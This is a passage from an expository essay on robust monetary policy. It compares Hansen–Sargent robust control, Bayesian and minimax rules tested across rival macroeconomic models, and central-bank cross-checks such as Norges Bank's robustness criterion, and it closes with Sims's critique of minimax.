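
For a constant shift, one can calculate the test's error rate by hand. Suppose the shocks have a standard deviation of 1 and there are 100 quarterly observations, or 25 years of data. The average of 100 such shocks has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the opponent shifts the mean by 0.2, the test picks whichever mean, 0 or 0.2, is closer to the observed average. The dividing line is at 0.1, which is one standard deviation of the average from either mean, so the test is wrong about 16% of the time. With a shift of 0.4, the dividing line is two standard deviations away, and the error rate falls to about 2%. Quadrupling the data would reduce the error rate as much as doubling the shift.

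Cateau reports that Hansen and Sargent recommend choosing θ so that the error chance is between 10% and 25%, depending on the case. With 100 observations, that range corresponds to a constant shift of 0.13 to 0.26 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is one point of inflation, the bank in the one-period example should raise its step from 1 to between 1.07 and 1.13. The step of 1.33 at θ = 2 guards against a shift of 0.67, which a test on 100 observations would miss only about once in 2,300 tries. Measured this way, doubts that the data can't settle justify only a small change in policy.

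Hansen and Sargent ran the same check on Laurence Ball's small model of an open economy. At θ = 25, a test on 147 observations would pick the wrong model a quarter of the time, and they considered it reasonable for a central bank to guard against distortions of that size.

Cateau applied the method to two models of the Canadian economy. In one, adapted from work by Jeffrey Fuhrer and George Moore, workers negotiate wage contracts that last three quarters. In the other, adapted from Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Charles Evans, firms that don't reset their prices raise them in line with the previous quarter's inflation. The bank follows a rule that sets its interest rate from the previous quarter's rate, inflation and the output gap. The recommended error chances correspond to θ between about 1.5 and 1.8 in the wage-contract model, and between 5 and 9 in the other. Cateau reports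 the degree of doubt as 1/θ, which is zero for a bank that trusts its model.

| Reference model | 1/θ | Weight on last quarter's rate | Weight on inflation | Weight on output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage contracts | 0 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Wage contracts | 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| Wage contracts | 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.36 | 0.37 |
| Wage contracts | 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.59 | 0.32 |
| Price indexing | 0 | 0.95 | 1.89 | 0.66 |
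| Price indexing | 0.22 | 0.95 | 1.89 | 0.66 |
| Price indexing | 50 | 0.93 | 1.94 | 0.60 |

In the wage-contract model, doubt changes the rule a great deal. The opponent does the most damage by making shocks last longer. A jump in contract prices affects inflation for 17 quarters in the reference model and 25 in the worst case, so the bank reacts more strongly to inflation. Even these figures assume slightly less doubt than the recommended range, which starts at a 1/θ of 0.55. In the price-indexing model, a reasonable amount of doubt leaves the rule almost unchanged, and even an absurd amount changes it little, because the rule that suits the reference model also suits the distorted one.

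### Does guarding against the worst mean reacting more strongly?

Barlevy lists five papers from 1999 to 2002 among the early applications that seemed to contradict Brainard. Some readers took the stronger policy responses in these applications to be a general property of the method.

The one-period example suggests why stronger responses were so common. The opponent in that example can only tamper with the shock, and the harm it does grows with the overshoot the bank leaves. A larger step limits that harm by reducing the overshoot. Much the same happens over many periods in Ball's model. The ordinary rule is most exposed to slow swings in inflation and output, so the opponent makes shocks persistent, although Ball's model assumes they are independent from one year to the next. The bank protects itself by adjusting interest rates more strongly.

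Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, checked how general this was. They used a two-equation model of the US economy by Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson. In it, inflation depends on its own past and the output gap, and the gap depends on its own past and the real interest rate. For each kind of doubt, they looked for the best Taylor-type rule. In the third row of the table below, the opponent can choose any pattern of errors, with θ as low as the model allows. In the last two rows, the opponent can choose only errors in the model's equations, and the rules shown are the ones that keep the economy stable under the largest such errors.

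| What the bank guards against | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's 1993 rule, for comparison | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing: it trusts the model | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Any pattern of shocks and model errors | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Any errors in the equations, including ones that change over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Such errors only in how interest rates affect output and output affects inflation | 3.0 | 1.73 |

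When the doubt is broadest, the rule raises the interest rate by more than six points for a one-point rise in inflation, which no modern central bank in a rich country would contemplate. Onatski and Stock attribute this to the worst case the bank fears, an economy that is unstable by itself and that policy barely affects. The responses become weaker as the doubt becomes more specific. When the errors stay fixed over time, the rules that tolerate the largest errors respond less to inflation than the ordinary rule does. Onatski and Stock still prefer to allow errors that change over time, because they see the two equations as a rough stand-in for something much more complicated.

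Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2001), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*, found a similar pattern in a US model where people look ahead. The bank responded more strongly than under the ordinary rule if it feared errors of an unknown kind or a one-time shift in the model's coefficients, and less strongly if it feared that it had the lags wrong. A bank that worried only about how past output affects current demand would have followed almost exactly the rule they estimated for the Federal Reserve. Such a worry could explain Rudebusch's puzzle of why the Fed moved less than the models recommended, but Tetlow and von zur Muehlen say that the match isn't enough evidence that the Fed reasoned this way. With so many possible doubts to choose from, it isn't very surprising that one fits the Fed's behaviour.

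The clearest counterexample is Barlevy's worst-case version of Brainard's problem, from the previous section. If the best guess of policy's effect is 1 but the effect could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the minimax step for a 2-point overshoot is 1.6 instead of 2. A step of 1.6 misses by 1.2 points at either extreme, and any other step would miss by more at one of them.

A small change to the one-period example reverses its result as well. Suppose the opponent can no longer add to inflation but can weaken the bank's step by a fraction v, at a penalty of θv²:

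(s − (1 − v)x)² + x² − θv²

With s = 2 and θ = 2, the best step is about 0.69, compared with 1 when there is no model doubt and 1.33 when the opponent could shift inflation directly. The criterion and θ are the same in both games, so the difference between 0.69 and 1.33 comes entirely from what the opponent can change and what it is penalized for. In the original game, the opponent could also imitate a weak policy, but it was penalized for the whole resulting shift in inflation. Here, a larger step lets it do more damage for the same penalty.

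The robust policy also depends on which movements in the economy the opponent can tamper with. In *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, Onatski and Williams (2003) returned to the Rudebusch–Svensson model and estimated the size of its likely errors from data. For moderately strong rules, the worst errors were in very slow movements. In this model, an output gap that stays open keeps pushing inflation up, so a small, lasting error does enormous damage unless the bank reacts strongly. Onatski and Williams argue that a model built to explain booms and recessions should not be relied on for such slow movements. When they allowed errors only in movements lasting between 6 and 32 quarters, the robust rules became less aggressive, the minimax rule most of all.

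Even with slow movements included, their minimax rule raised the interest rate by 2.0 points for each point of inflation and 1.0 for each point of the output gap, compared with 2.1 and 1.2 for the best rule when there was no doubt about the model. When they estimated the doubt from data, most of the extra aggressiveness that Onatski and Stock had found in the same model disappeared.

Some of the disagreement is about what "stronger" means. Marc Giannoni's 2002 paper is on Barlevy's list, and Barlevy explains its logic with a trade-off. Suppose a shock raises inflation by 2 points, and the bank cares equally about inflation and the output gap. If lowering the output gap by 1 point lowers inflation by 1 point, the bank should let inflation rise by 1 point and accept a gap of −1. If it might lower inflation by only half a point, then in the worst case reducing inflation requires giving up twice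 as much output, and the minimax bank lets inflation rise by 1.6 points. It is more aggressive in protecting output but less aggressive in controlling inflation.

Cateau's wage-contract rules are similarly hard to label. At a 1/θ of 0.5, the bank's immediate response to inflation is two thirds stronger than without doubt, while its response to the output gap is 40% weaker. It also puts less weight on last quarter's rate, so less of each move carries over. As a result, doubt barely changes the long-run response to inflation. If inflation stayed a point higher permanently, with no output gap, the bank would eventually raise its rate by 6.8 points with doubt and 7.0 without it.

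Dennis found weaker responses in a standard model where households and firms look ahead and the bank can commit to future policy. He set the error chance at 10% for 200 observations. The opponent concentrated on the supply side, raising the persistence of shocks to firms' price markups from 0.80 to about 0.89. It raised the persistence of the demand shock only to about 0.84. Supply shocks do more damage because they raise prices without raising demand, so the bank has to hold down spending to bring inflation back down.

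The bank in this model responded less to such a shock than a bank without doubts would have. When Dennis also let it worry about distortions to the public's expectations, its policy was exactly the same as without doubts, because its promises about future policy already protected it. In a second model, wages as well as prices adjust slowly. After a shock that improved productivity and lowered inflation, the bank with doubts first cut rates further than the one without, then quickly raised them again. Dennis describes the robust policies as attenuated, which fits the first model better than the second.

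None of these papers shows that robust control is inherently bold or cautious. When the doubt is about persistence, as in the previous section, Bayesian and minimax policies both react more strongly, so the choice of criterion doesn't explain the stronger reaction. To find out whether its own doubts should make it react more or less strongly, a central bank has to solve the problem for its own model.

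### Signs of a bad setup

This method can give staff an answer even if they have set the problem up badly, so they should check more than the recommended interest rate. The most useful check is whether the worst case is plausible when expressed in ordinary units. Dennis's example passes easily, since a central bank could well mistake a persistence of 0.89 for 0.80. In the one-period example at θ = 1.05, inflation in the worst case overshoots the forecast by about 1.8 points, which somebody would have noticed if it had gone on for years. Onatski and Williams found the problem with slow movements by inspecting the worst cases for different rules, and they count this as one of the benefits of minimax analysis.

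It also helps to solve the problem for several values of θ. In Cateau's wage-contract model, raising 1/θ from zero to 0.1 adds 0.06 to the inflation response, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.23. When the policy changes at an increasing rate like this, θ is probably approaching the value at which the game breaks down. The choice between a 10% and a 25% error chance, which is only a convention, can then affect the policy more than anything the bank knows about the economy.

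Another warning sign is a worst case that is disastrous under every policy. Onatski and Williams found this when they first estimated the possible errors with few prior assumptions. Every simple rule they tried made the economy unstable in the worst case, so they couldn't choose between the rules on that basis. They then assumed in advance that the economy would probably stay stable under Taylor's original rule, which narrowed the set of errors enough for them to choose. That assumption is plausible, but it makes their minimax rule depend partly on a judgement about probabilities.

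A rule that withstands the opponent's errors can also be fragile to ordinary ones. Onatski and Williams computed an "extremely robust" rule for the Rudebusch–Svensson model, one that guarded against shocks of any pattern. They then changed the model's coefficients slightly, so that a higher interest rate cut spending sharply at first and most of the effect reversed a quarter later. The new coefficients were well within the statistical margin of error, inside even a 20% confidence region, but the rule made the economy unstable. A version of Taylor's rule kept it stable throughout a 60% region. The robust rule moved interest rates a lot, and its design didn't allow for those moves having different effects from the ones the model predicted. Staff can run this test on any rule by varying the coefficients they are least sure of.

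Detection-error probabilities won't catch every mistake. Dennis found an error in an earlier Hansen–Sargent procedure for calculating what happens when the bank follows its robust rule and the reference model is right. In his model with slowly adjusting wages, the procedure could produce interest-rate swings that grew without limit, even though the economy was stable both when the bank had no doubts and in the worst case. The detection-error probability was still above 49%, which would normally mean that the bank had hardly any doubts. It didn't reveal the problem because it compared only the shocks, not interest rates or output. A plot of the interest rate would have revealed it. Hansen and Sargent changed their formulation after Dennis told them about the error.

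Finally, a policy that barely changes with θ isn't necessarily safe. The rule in Cateau's price-indexing model hardly changed, yet the Bank of Canada had good reason to doubt that model. It predicts that a one-point rate rise lowers inflation by 0.72% after four quarters, while the wage-contract model, which Cateau also treats as a plausible description of Canada, predicts a fall of 0.07% after 14 quarters. Cateau concludes that a sensible θ may produce a set of models that are all much like the reference model. This is adequate for a bank that believes it has the main features of the economy right, but a bank that can't choose between two very different models needs to test its policy in both.

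## Testing a policy in rival models

Economists' disputes about how an economy works are often about something basic, such as whether people look ahead. Robust control built around one side's model gives little protection if the other side is right. As Sargent pointed out in 1999, the shocks that the opponent alters still pass through the equations of the reference model. If people in that model foresee the central bank's next moves, they still foresee them in the worst case.

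Levin and Williams therefore tested policies in all three of their US models. In the forward-looking model, inflation and output persist only if the shocks do. In the backward-looking one, the Rudebusch–Svensson model, expected future policy has no effect, and a rate rise takes several years to work fully. The third, adapted from Jeffrey Fuhrer, lies between the two: people look ahead, but habit makes them slow to change their spending, and inflation depends partly on its own past. Patrick Minford suggested imagining a committee whose members each believe in a different model, and a robust rule as one whose results they can all accept, even if none of them likes it best.

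To judge how much extra loss is acceptable, Levin and Williams compared the US economy in the 1970s and the 1990s. With equal weights on inflation and output, the loss was about 125% higher in the 1970s. They would call a policy satisfactory if its loss was 25% or even 50% above the best possible, and unacceptable if it was much more than 100% above.

By that standard, policies designed for one model did badly in the others. The best policy for the forward-looking model raised the loss in the habit model by 60% to 127%, depending on the weights in the loss function. If the bank gave output no weight, the increase was more than 3,000%. In the backward-looking model, the same policy made the economy unstable every time.

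### Why a good rule fails elsewhere

The best simple rule for the forward-looking model gives last quarter's interest rate a weight of about 1.5. Economists call such a rule super-inertial, because any rise in the rate leads to a bigger one next quarter unless inflation or output falls enough to prevent it. An invented example shows how this can work in one economy and fail in another. Measure everything as a distance from its normal level, and suppose the bank follows the rule

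real rate = 1.5 × last quarter's real rate + 1.5 × inflation

In a forward-looking economy, let inflation equal next quarter's expected inflation minus 0.1 times the real rate. In a backward-looking one, let it equal last quarter's inflation minus 0.1 times last quarter's real rate. A shock adds one point to inflation in quarter 0.

| Quarter | Inflation, forward-looking | Real rate, forward-looking | Inflation, backward-looking | Real rate, backward-looking |
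|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | −0.37 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 3.53 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 6.03 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.45 | −0.11 | 8.89 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.37 | −1.00 | 11.85 |

People who look ahead know that the bank will keep raising the interest rate every quarter until inflation falls. This threat nearly halves the initial jump in inflation, which then runs a little below normal and brings the rate back down. In the backward-looking economy, nobody reacts to the threat, so the bank has to carry it out. The rate keeps climbing after inflation has fallen below normal, and the economy swings more and more widely.

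Robust control built around one model can make this worse. In 2001 Marc Giannoni allowed for statistical error in the coefficients of the forward-looking model and got a rule with even more inertia than the ordinary one. Onatski and Stock's robust rules, by contrast, ignore last quarter's rate. Levin and Williams found that rules of this type do acceptably in the backward-looking model but poorly in the two models where people look ahead. The statistical error within each model is small compared with the differences between the models.

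### One rule for three models

Levin and Williams then looked for rules that would work in all three models. They considered rules that set the interest rate based on its previous value, inflation and the output gap. The table gives the losses when inflation and output have equal weight and rate changes have half that weight.

| Rule chosen for | Weight on last quarter's rate | Loss, forward-looking | Loss, habit | Loss, backward-looking |
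|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy in each model | – | 9.6 | 19.5 | 11.3 |
| Forward-looking model | 1.5 | 10.0 | 28.8 | Unstable |
| Habit model | 0.9 | 12.0 | 21.4 | 77.3 |
| Backward-looking model | 0.1 | 14.4 | 25.8 | 11.5 |
| Lowest average loss (Bayesian) | 0.6 | 12.1 | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| Lowest worst loss (minimax) | 0.9 | 12.3 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

The Bayesian rule, which treats the models as equally likely, comes within 26% of the best possible loss in every model. For every positive weight on output tested, its average loss is 14% to 24% above the best. Committee members could disagree considerably about which model is most likely and still agree on a similar rule.

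The minimax rule is a worse compromise than the Bayesian rule. The habit model has a high loss under any policy, so a minimax bank attends mostly to that model. It lets the loss in the backward-looking model rise from 11.3 to 21.5 because, up to that point, the habit model is still the worst case. The minimax rule's largest regret is 10.2, against 3.0 for the Bayesian rule. The minimax rule is also fragile. Its published coefficients match those of the rule for the habit model to one decimal place, but the habit-model rule produces a loss of 77.3 in the backward-looking model rather than 21.5.

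As long as output counted toward the loss, more complicated rules that also let the bank react to older interest rates and output gaps barely reduced the average loss, because such details improve the fit to one model at a time. Dropping last quarter's interest rate from the rule raised the average loss by 10% with the weights in the table, and by 20% when rate changes counted as much as inflation.

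Under strict inflation targeting, where the bank cares only about inflation and rate changes, no simple rule does well in all three models. The Bayesian rule's average loss is 57% to 75% above the best. In the two models where people look ahead, the bank can influence inflation through expectations, and the best rule hardly reacts to the output gap. In the backward-looking model, interest rates affect inflation only through output, so the best rule reacts strongly to the gap. A compromise is easier when the bank also cares about output, because it then has a reason to react to the gap in every model.

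A rule's success across several models means less if the models are alike. Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, found one rule that performed very well in five US models. It reacts to the output gap and to forecast inflation a year ahead, and it changes the interest rate gradually. But people in all five models form expectations that are consistent with the model, so the comparison left out models in which people base their expectations on the past. Sargent had already warned that the comforting results of an earlier study of this kind might only reflect how similar its models were.

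Levin and Williams then tested their own Bayesian rule in five more models, four of which had been in that comparison. With some weight on output, its losses in those four were 26% to 68% above the best, which they call reasonable "although not stellar". Part of the excess probably comes from protecting against the backward-looking model.

### Fault tolerance

A compromise policy can work well in two models whose best policies are very different, provided that moderate departures from each model's best policy do little harm in that model. Levin and Williams call this property of a model fault tolerance, an engineering term for a system's ability to keep working despite faults. To test for it, they start from the model's best rule, change one coefficient at a time, and see how quickly the loss rises. If it rises slowly for every coefficient, the model is fault-tolerant.

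They distinguish four cases, illustrated here with invented numbers. A policy's best setting is 0 in model A and 1 in model B. In each model, the extra loss grows with the square of the distance from that model's best setting. The compromise setting minimizes the larger of the two extra losses.

| Case | Extra loss in A at B's best setting | Extra loss in B at A's best setting | Compromise setting | Extra loss at the compromise |
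|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual tolerance | 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 5% in each |
| Asymmetric tolerance | 20% | 320% | 0.8 | 13% in each |
| Mutual intolerance | 320% | 320% | 0.5 | 80% in each |
| Catastrophic intolerance | Unstable | Unstable | None | Every setting makes at least one economy unstable |

The models' recommended settings are equally far apart in all four cases, but the cases differ in how much outcomes worsen when policy departs from those settings. When tolerance is asymmetric, the compromise lies close to the setting for the less tolerant model, even if nobody thinks that model is more likely to be right.

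Something similar happens with the real models when policymakers also care about output. The forward-looking model is very tolerant. Its best rule is super-inertial, but a moderately inertial rule does almost as well. The main limit comes from the backward-looking model, which requires a weight of at most about 0.75 on last quarter's interest rate, and the habit model rules out a very strong response to inflation. Under strict inflation targeting, all three models still tolerate a range of responses to inflation, but each tolerates little deviation from its best response to the output gap, and those best responses are far apart. Because these checks change one coefficient at a time, they can miss harmful combinations, so Levin and Williams use them to understand a compromise rule rather than to choose one.

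### What insurance costs

The European Central Bank faced an unusually severe version of this problem when the euro was launched in 1999. No data existed yet for the euro area under a single currency, so the bank's economists estimated their models on figures combined from countries that had run separate monetary policies. *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area* (Kuester and Wieland, 2008) compares four of the bank's models. The area-wide model, which the bank used in forecasting, is mostly backward-looking. In the other three, people look ahead. Two of these are small models that differ in their wage contracts, and the third is a larger one by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters that derives behaviour from the choices of households and firms.

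Under the same policy rule, inflation settles within a year in one of the small models, while in the area-wide model a rate rise has its biggest effect on inflation after more than five years. Yet the persistence of inflation and output in all four models was almost entirely within the range consistent with the data.

Compared with a Bayesian rule that gave the models equal probabilities, the minimax rule cut the worst loss by about 7%. It raised the expected loss by 17% under strict inflation targeting, by 9% when output had half the weight of inflation, and by 6% when the weights were equal. Kuester and Wieland consider these increases moderate in exchange for full insurance.

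Kuester and Wieland view insurance more favourably than Levin and Williams do, partly because they measure the added loss differently. A percentage increase in loss can look alarming when the best possible loss is small. Kuester and Wieland therefore ask how much more inflation would have to vary to do the same damage, if output and interest rates varied no more than under the best rule. In one strict-targeting case, a rule designed for another model raises the loss in the Smets–Wouters model by 53%. That is equivalent to raising the standard deviation of inflation from 0.82 to 0.98 percentage points, an "inflation premium" of 0.16 points that few people would notice.

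The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the difference, though. The same calculation for Levin and Williams's Bayesian rule under strict targeting gives premiums of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 points, compared with 0.07 to 0.16 for the euro-area rule. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the American ones use quarterly inflation, which varies more than annual inflation. But the euro-area rule also came closer to the best in each model in percentage terms, with extra losses of 7% to 53%, against 38% to 127% for the Bayesian rule. The best policy probably differs more among the American models. A central bank can't assume from the European result that a compromise rule will add little to losses in its own set of models.

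Kuester and Wieland still advise the ECB against pure minimax. A Bayesian would choose the minimax rule only if they assigned a probability of 96% to 100% to one of the four models, the small one with the more slowly adjusting wages. This supports Christopher Sims's objection that minimax often implies beliefs nobody would defend. This small model determines the minimax choice because its losses are high under any policy, not because the evidence favours it. Under strict targeting, inflation in this model has a standard deviation of 1.6 points even with the best rule, compared with 0.9 in the area-wide model.

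The minimax rule also leaves little margin for error. If the bank gives last quarter's interest rate slightly too much weight, results in the area-wide model worsen sharply. The Bayesian rule tolerates such mistakes better.

Finally, a minimax bank can't use new evidence about which model is more likely. Kuester and Wieland gave each of four models a probability of 25% at the start of 1999 and updated the probabilities with each quarter's data. By the end of 2005, the small model with the faster-adjusting wages had reached about 70% and the other three about 10% each. These changes don't affect the minimax rule, which stays the same as long as the model behind the worst case remains on the list. The probabilities are rough because the calculation uses revised data and assumes that the ECB followed one rule throughout.

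### Mixing the two criteria

Kuester and Wieland propose a mixture of the kind shown in the last column of the opening table on holding or raising rates. The bank chooses the rule that minimises

(1 − e) × expected loss + e × worst loss

where e, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much insurance it wants. If e is 0.5 and the four models are equally likely, the worst model counts for 62.5% of the decision and each of the others for 12.5%.

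Under strict inflation targeting, the mixed rule has a premium of 0.24 points in the area-wide model, compared with 0.57 for the minimax rule and 0.12 for the Bayesian rule. In the worst-case model, its premium is 0.02, compared with 0.07 for the Bayesian rule. The mixed rule also tolerates small errors better than the minimax rule.

The mixture still needs sensible probabilities. When Kuester and Wieland kept e at 0.5 but put nearly all the probability on the Smets–Wouters model, the rule again became fragile in the area-wide model. Putting nearly all of it on the area-wide model made the rule sturdier than even the Bayesian rule with equal probabilities. A committee that can't agree on probabilities should therefore be wary of giving a high probability to a model that favours a lot of inertia.

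The mixed criterion lets the bank learn, but learning changed little in this case. As the probabilities shifted between 1999 and 2005, the Bayesian rule changed slowly and the mixed rule stayed broadly the same. Both gave last quarter's rate a moderate weight and responded to the output gap, although the bank cared about output only for its effect on inflation. The formula doesn't determine the value of e. Kuester and Wieland suggest that policymakers try several values and examine the losses each would bring and the probabilities that would justify it.

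### How central banks cross-check

Central banks have mostly used simple rules as a check on decisions they reach in other ways. In 1995 Janet Yellen, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, told colleagues that the Taylor rule gave her a rough sense of whether the interest rate was reasonable. According to Levin and colleagues, the Bank of Canada used the reference rule in its main model as a rough benchmark.

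Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, went further and made robustness a published criterion. It began using explicit criteria for its interest-rate forecasts in November 2005, and *When does an interest rate path "look good"?* (Qvigstad 2006) set out six. By 2012 the bank had three: policy should bring inflation back to target, balance inflation against output, and be robust. The bank explained that a robust policy reduces the risk of a dangerous build-up of debt and asset prices, and makes "acceptable developments in inflation and output" likely under other assumptions about how the economy works (Norges Bank 2012).

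The second half of that definition is close to what Levin and Williams tested. To apply it in its main model, the bank used the loss function

(inflation − target)² + 0.75 × (output gap)² + 0.25 × (rate − previous rate)² + 0.05 × (rate − normal rate)²

and counted the last three terms towards robustness. None of them involves a second model. They make policy gradual and keep the rate near normal, which helps against some errors but not all. If inflation is more persistent than the model assumes, for instance, slow rate changes make the problem worse. The bank acknowledged that it might sometimes need to respond more aggressively than usual to prevent a particularly bad outcome.

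A year later, the two halves of the criterion conflicted. Inflation was well below the 2.5% target, while house prices and household debt were rising fast. Norges Bank (2013) forecast a higher policy rate than its model implied because of the danger from debt. It admitted that robustness was particularly hard to specify in a model and would continue to require judgement.

The same report compared the forecast with several simple rules, including a "model-robust" one based on calculations in various models of the Norwegian economy. Taylor's rule implied a somewhat higher rate than the forecast. The model-robust rule, which was the bank's rule for coping with doubt about models, implied a lower one, even though the bank was setting a higher rate for the sake of robustness. The bank used that rule as a cross-check and kept its forecast.

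The bank referred readers to research analyzing the rule, including Hoen's master's thesis, *The Golden Interest Rule* (2012). Hoen had five models of Norway, three of which were versions of the bank's main model. She chose rules for their average performance in three of the five models and checked them using both fault tolerance and Kuester and Wieland's inflation premium. Her preferred rule changes the interest rate with moderate inertia. Its long-run coefficients are 3 on inflation, twice Taylor's, and 1.5 on the output gap, three times Taylor's.

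Her rules also did well in the two models she had left out of the calculation, but both were related to one she had included. A backward-looking model from outside that family was a harder test, and including it had a large effect on the result. When she left it out, the average rule became more aggressive and did better in the other models, but its loss in the backward-looking model at least doubled.

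In *Robustifying optimal monetary policy using simple rules as cross-checks*, Norges Bank researchers Ilbas, Røisland and Sveen (2012) add a penalty to the central bank's usual loss function for straying from a simple Taylor-type rule. The bank then follows the policy that is best in its own model unless that policy is far from the rule. They studied the method in three models of the US economy and found that it can prevent disasters when the bank's model is wrong. The larger the penalty, the worse the bank performs if its model is right.

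### Running the test

A group that wants to test its own policy this way could proceed as follows.

1. Choose models that represent the actual dispute, including one that most of the group doubts. Set at least one aside, preferably from a different family.
2. Agree on the loss function before seeing results, then repeat the exercise with other weights.
3. Find the best simple rule for each model, and run it in all the others.
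4. Change the coefficients of each rule, first separately and then together, to see how much error each model tolerates.
5. Look for a compromise with the lowest expected loss, or with a mixture of expected and worst loss. Write down its shortfall in each model in ordinary units, and the probabilities that would justify choosing it.
6. Run the compromise in the models set aside at the start.

The clearest sign that no robust policy exists is that every rule makes the economy unstable in at least one model. More often, some intermediate rules are stable in all the models, but even the best compromise has a shortfall the group would refuse to accept, comparable to the gap between the 1970s and the 1990s. A more complicated rule may not reduce the shortfall enough. When Levin and Williams increased the number of coefficients from three to six under strict inflation targeting, the average shortfall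 fell only from 57–75% to 49–63%.

It is also a bad sign if a small change in the probabilities assigned to the models changes the rule a lot. The group is then choosing between models, and calling the result a compromise hides that choice. It would do better to say which model it is prepared to be wrong about and look for evidence on the feature on which the models differ. For a bank that targets only inflation, that feature is whether inflation responds to expected policy or only to output.

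## Deciding which worst case counts

The tests in the previous section start from a list of models. Under minimax, whoever draws up that list largely decides the policy, because the model with the highest losses determines the choice. Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, argued that economists applying robust control to monetary policy had drawn up their lists badly, and he also thought minimax was a poor way to make the final choice.

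### Sims's objections to minimax

Sims begins by distinguishing how people decide from how they should. Worst-case reasoning explains some choices people make, such as avoiding the urn with unknown contents, but that doesn't make them good choices. Minimax can violate the sure-thing principle, and he would not advise any policymaker to do that.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) sets out another of Ellsberg's examples, which shows how the violation happens. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

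| The bet wins on | Lowest possible chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Someone who judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning prefers red to black, but prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The last two bets both win if the ball is yellow, and otherwise they are the same as the bets on black and red. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers red to black should therefore also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

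Such preferences can lead to a sure loss. Suppose someone puts the chance of persistent inflation between 10% and 60% and owns two tickets. One pays £100 if inflation persists and the other pays £100 if it fades, so together they are certain to pay £100. The first ticket is worth £10 on average in its worst case, and the second is worth £40 in its own. If the owner judges each offer separately, she will sell the first for £11 and the second for £41, and end up with £52 instead of £100. She would refuse if she considered both sales together. Sims objects to applying minimax afresh to each choice. This is a real danger for a committee that meets every few weeks, because it may have a different worst case in mind each time.

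Sims sees minimax as a shortcut to a prior, meaning the probabilities given to the models before the next evidence arrives. He thinks a central bank has less excuse for shortcuts than someone buying a washing machine. Staff should work out which prior would justify the minimax policy and ask whether they believe it, as in the euro-area study. Sims accepts that ordinary Bayesian work needs the same check. Economists often choose priors for convenience, and a committee that never states its prior may be acting on one it would reject if it were written down.

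The check isn't always possible. Barlevy gives the example of a hiker who walks a mile into a forest from a long straight road and forgets which way he came. If he walks a mile in any direction and then follows a circle around his starting point, he will reach the road within about 7.3 miles. The path with the shortest worst case gets him there within 6.4 miles. No set of probabilities for the road's direction makes that path the shortest on average, so there is no prior to inspect.

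### Small doubts and large ones

Sims also worried about what three applications of robust control left out. In these applications, Giannoni, Onatski and Stock, and Hansen and Sargent used equations that hold approximately when the economy is near its normal state, and studied what would happen if those equations were somewhat wrong. Sims thought two other doubts mattered more.

One question was whether steadily higher inflation raises or lowers output in the long run. He saw weak evidence for both views. The applications couldn't address this question because they either ruled out such an effect or treated output above normal and output below it as equally bad.

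The other was a deflationary spiral. If a central bank aims for very low inflation, a surprise in investment returns or in the government's budget could push its interest rate close to zero. After that, the government's taxes and spending would largely control the price level, and a government that ran growing surpluses while prices fell could make the deflation permanent. Sims thought the United States in the 1930s and Japan in the 1990s had come close to such a policy. None of the three applications included the lower bound on interest rates or any role for fiscal policy.

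Brainard's formula shows how measuring only changes from the normal state can hide a large effect. Suppose inflation would normally be 2 points above target without any policy, and the effect of policy again averages 1 with a variance of 0.25. A bank certain of the effect takes a step of 2 in normal times, and a bank with doubts takes a step of 1.6. If a shock adds 0.1 points to inflation, the first bank adds 0.1 to its step and the second adds 0.08. A study that measures only changes from the normal state will find the difference of 0.02 in the banks' responses to the shock but miss the difference of 0.4 in their normal steps.

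Sims suggests that careful economists might do this because they hesitate to put probabilities on publicly disputed questions and tend to assert their own school's answer instead. They then take great care over smaller doubts that nobody argues about.

Events after 2008 supported much of this criticism. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate almost to zero in December 2008 and kept it there for seven years. Onatski and Stock's rule for the broadest kind of doubt would have been impossible to follow. When inflation is one point below target and output is two points below potential, the rule requires a cut of nearly 12 points, which would take a normal rate of 4% to about −8%. The calculations behind the rule included the benefits of stimulus that no central bank could deliver.

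However, the spiral that Sims feared did not follow. US consumer prices fell for a few months in 2009 and then began rising again. The episode also doesn't favour Bayesian policy over minimax, since Brainard's formula has no lower bound either. A minimax bank that had included the bound in its models would have guarded against it. The failure came from leaving the bound out of the list of models, and a Bayesian bank with the same list would have failed too.

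### The case for distrusting any one prior

Hansen and Sargent reply to Sims that nobody can list all the models that might be true. Cogley and Sargent (2004) explain in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation* that a bank can attach probabilities to three named models, but not to the endless number of unnamed ones that differ slightly from its reference model. It can still ask which of those would do the most damage if it were true.

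Formenti reviews a related argument by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler. Someone who knows nothing about two possibilities may call them equally likely, and so may someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times, but only the second has evidence for those odds. Without such evidence, any particular prior is arbitrary, and admitting this may be more rational than choosing one for the sake of consistency.

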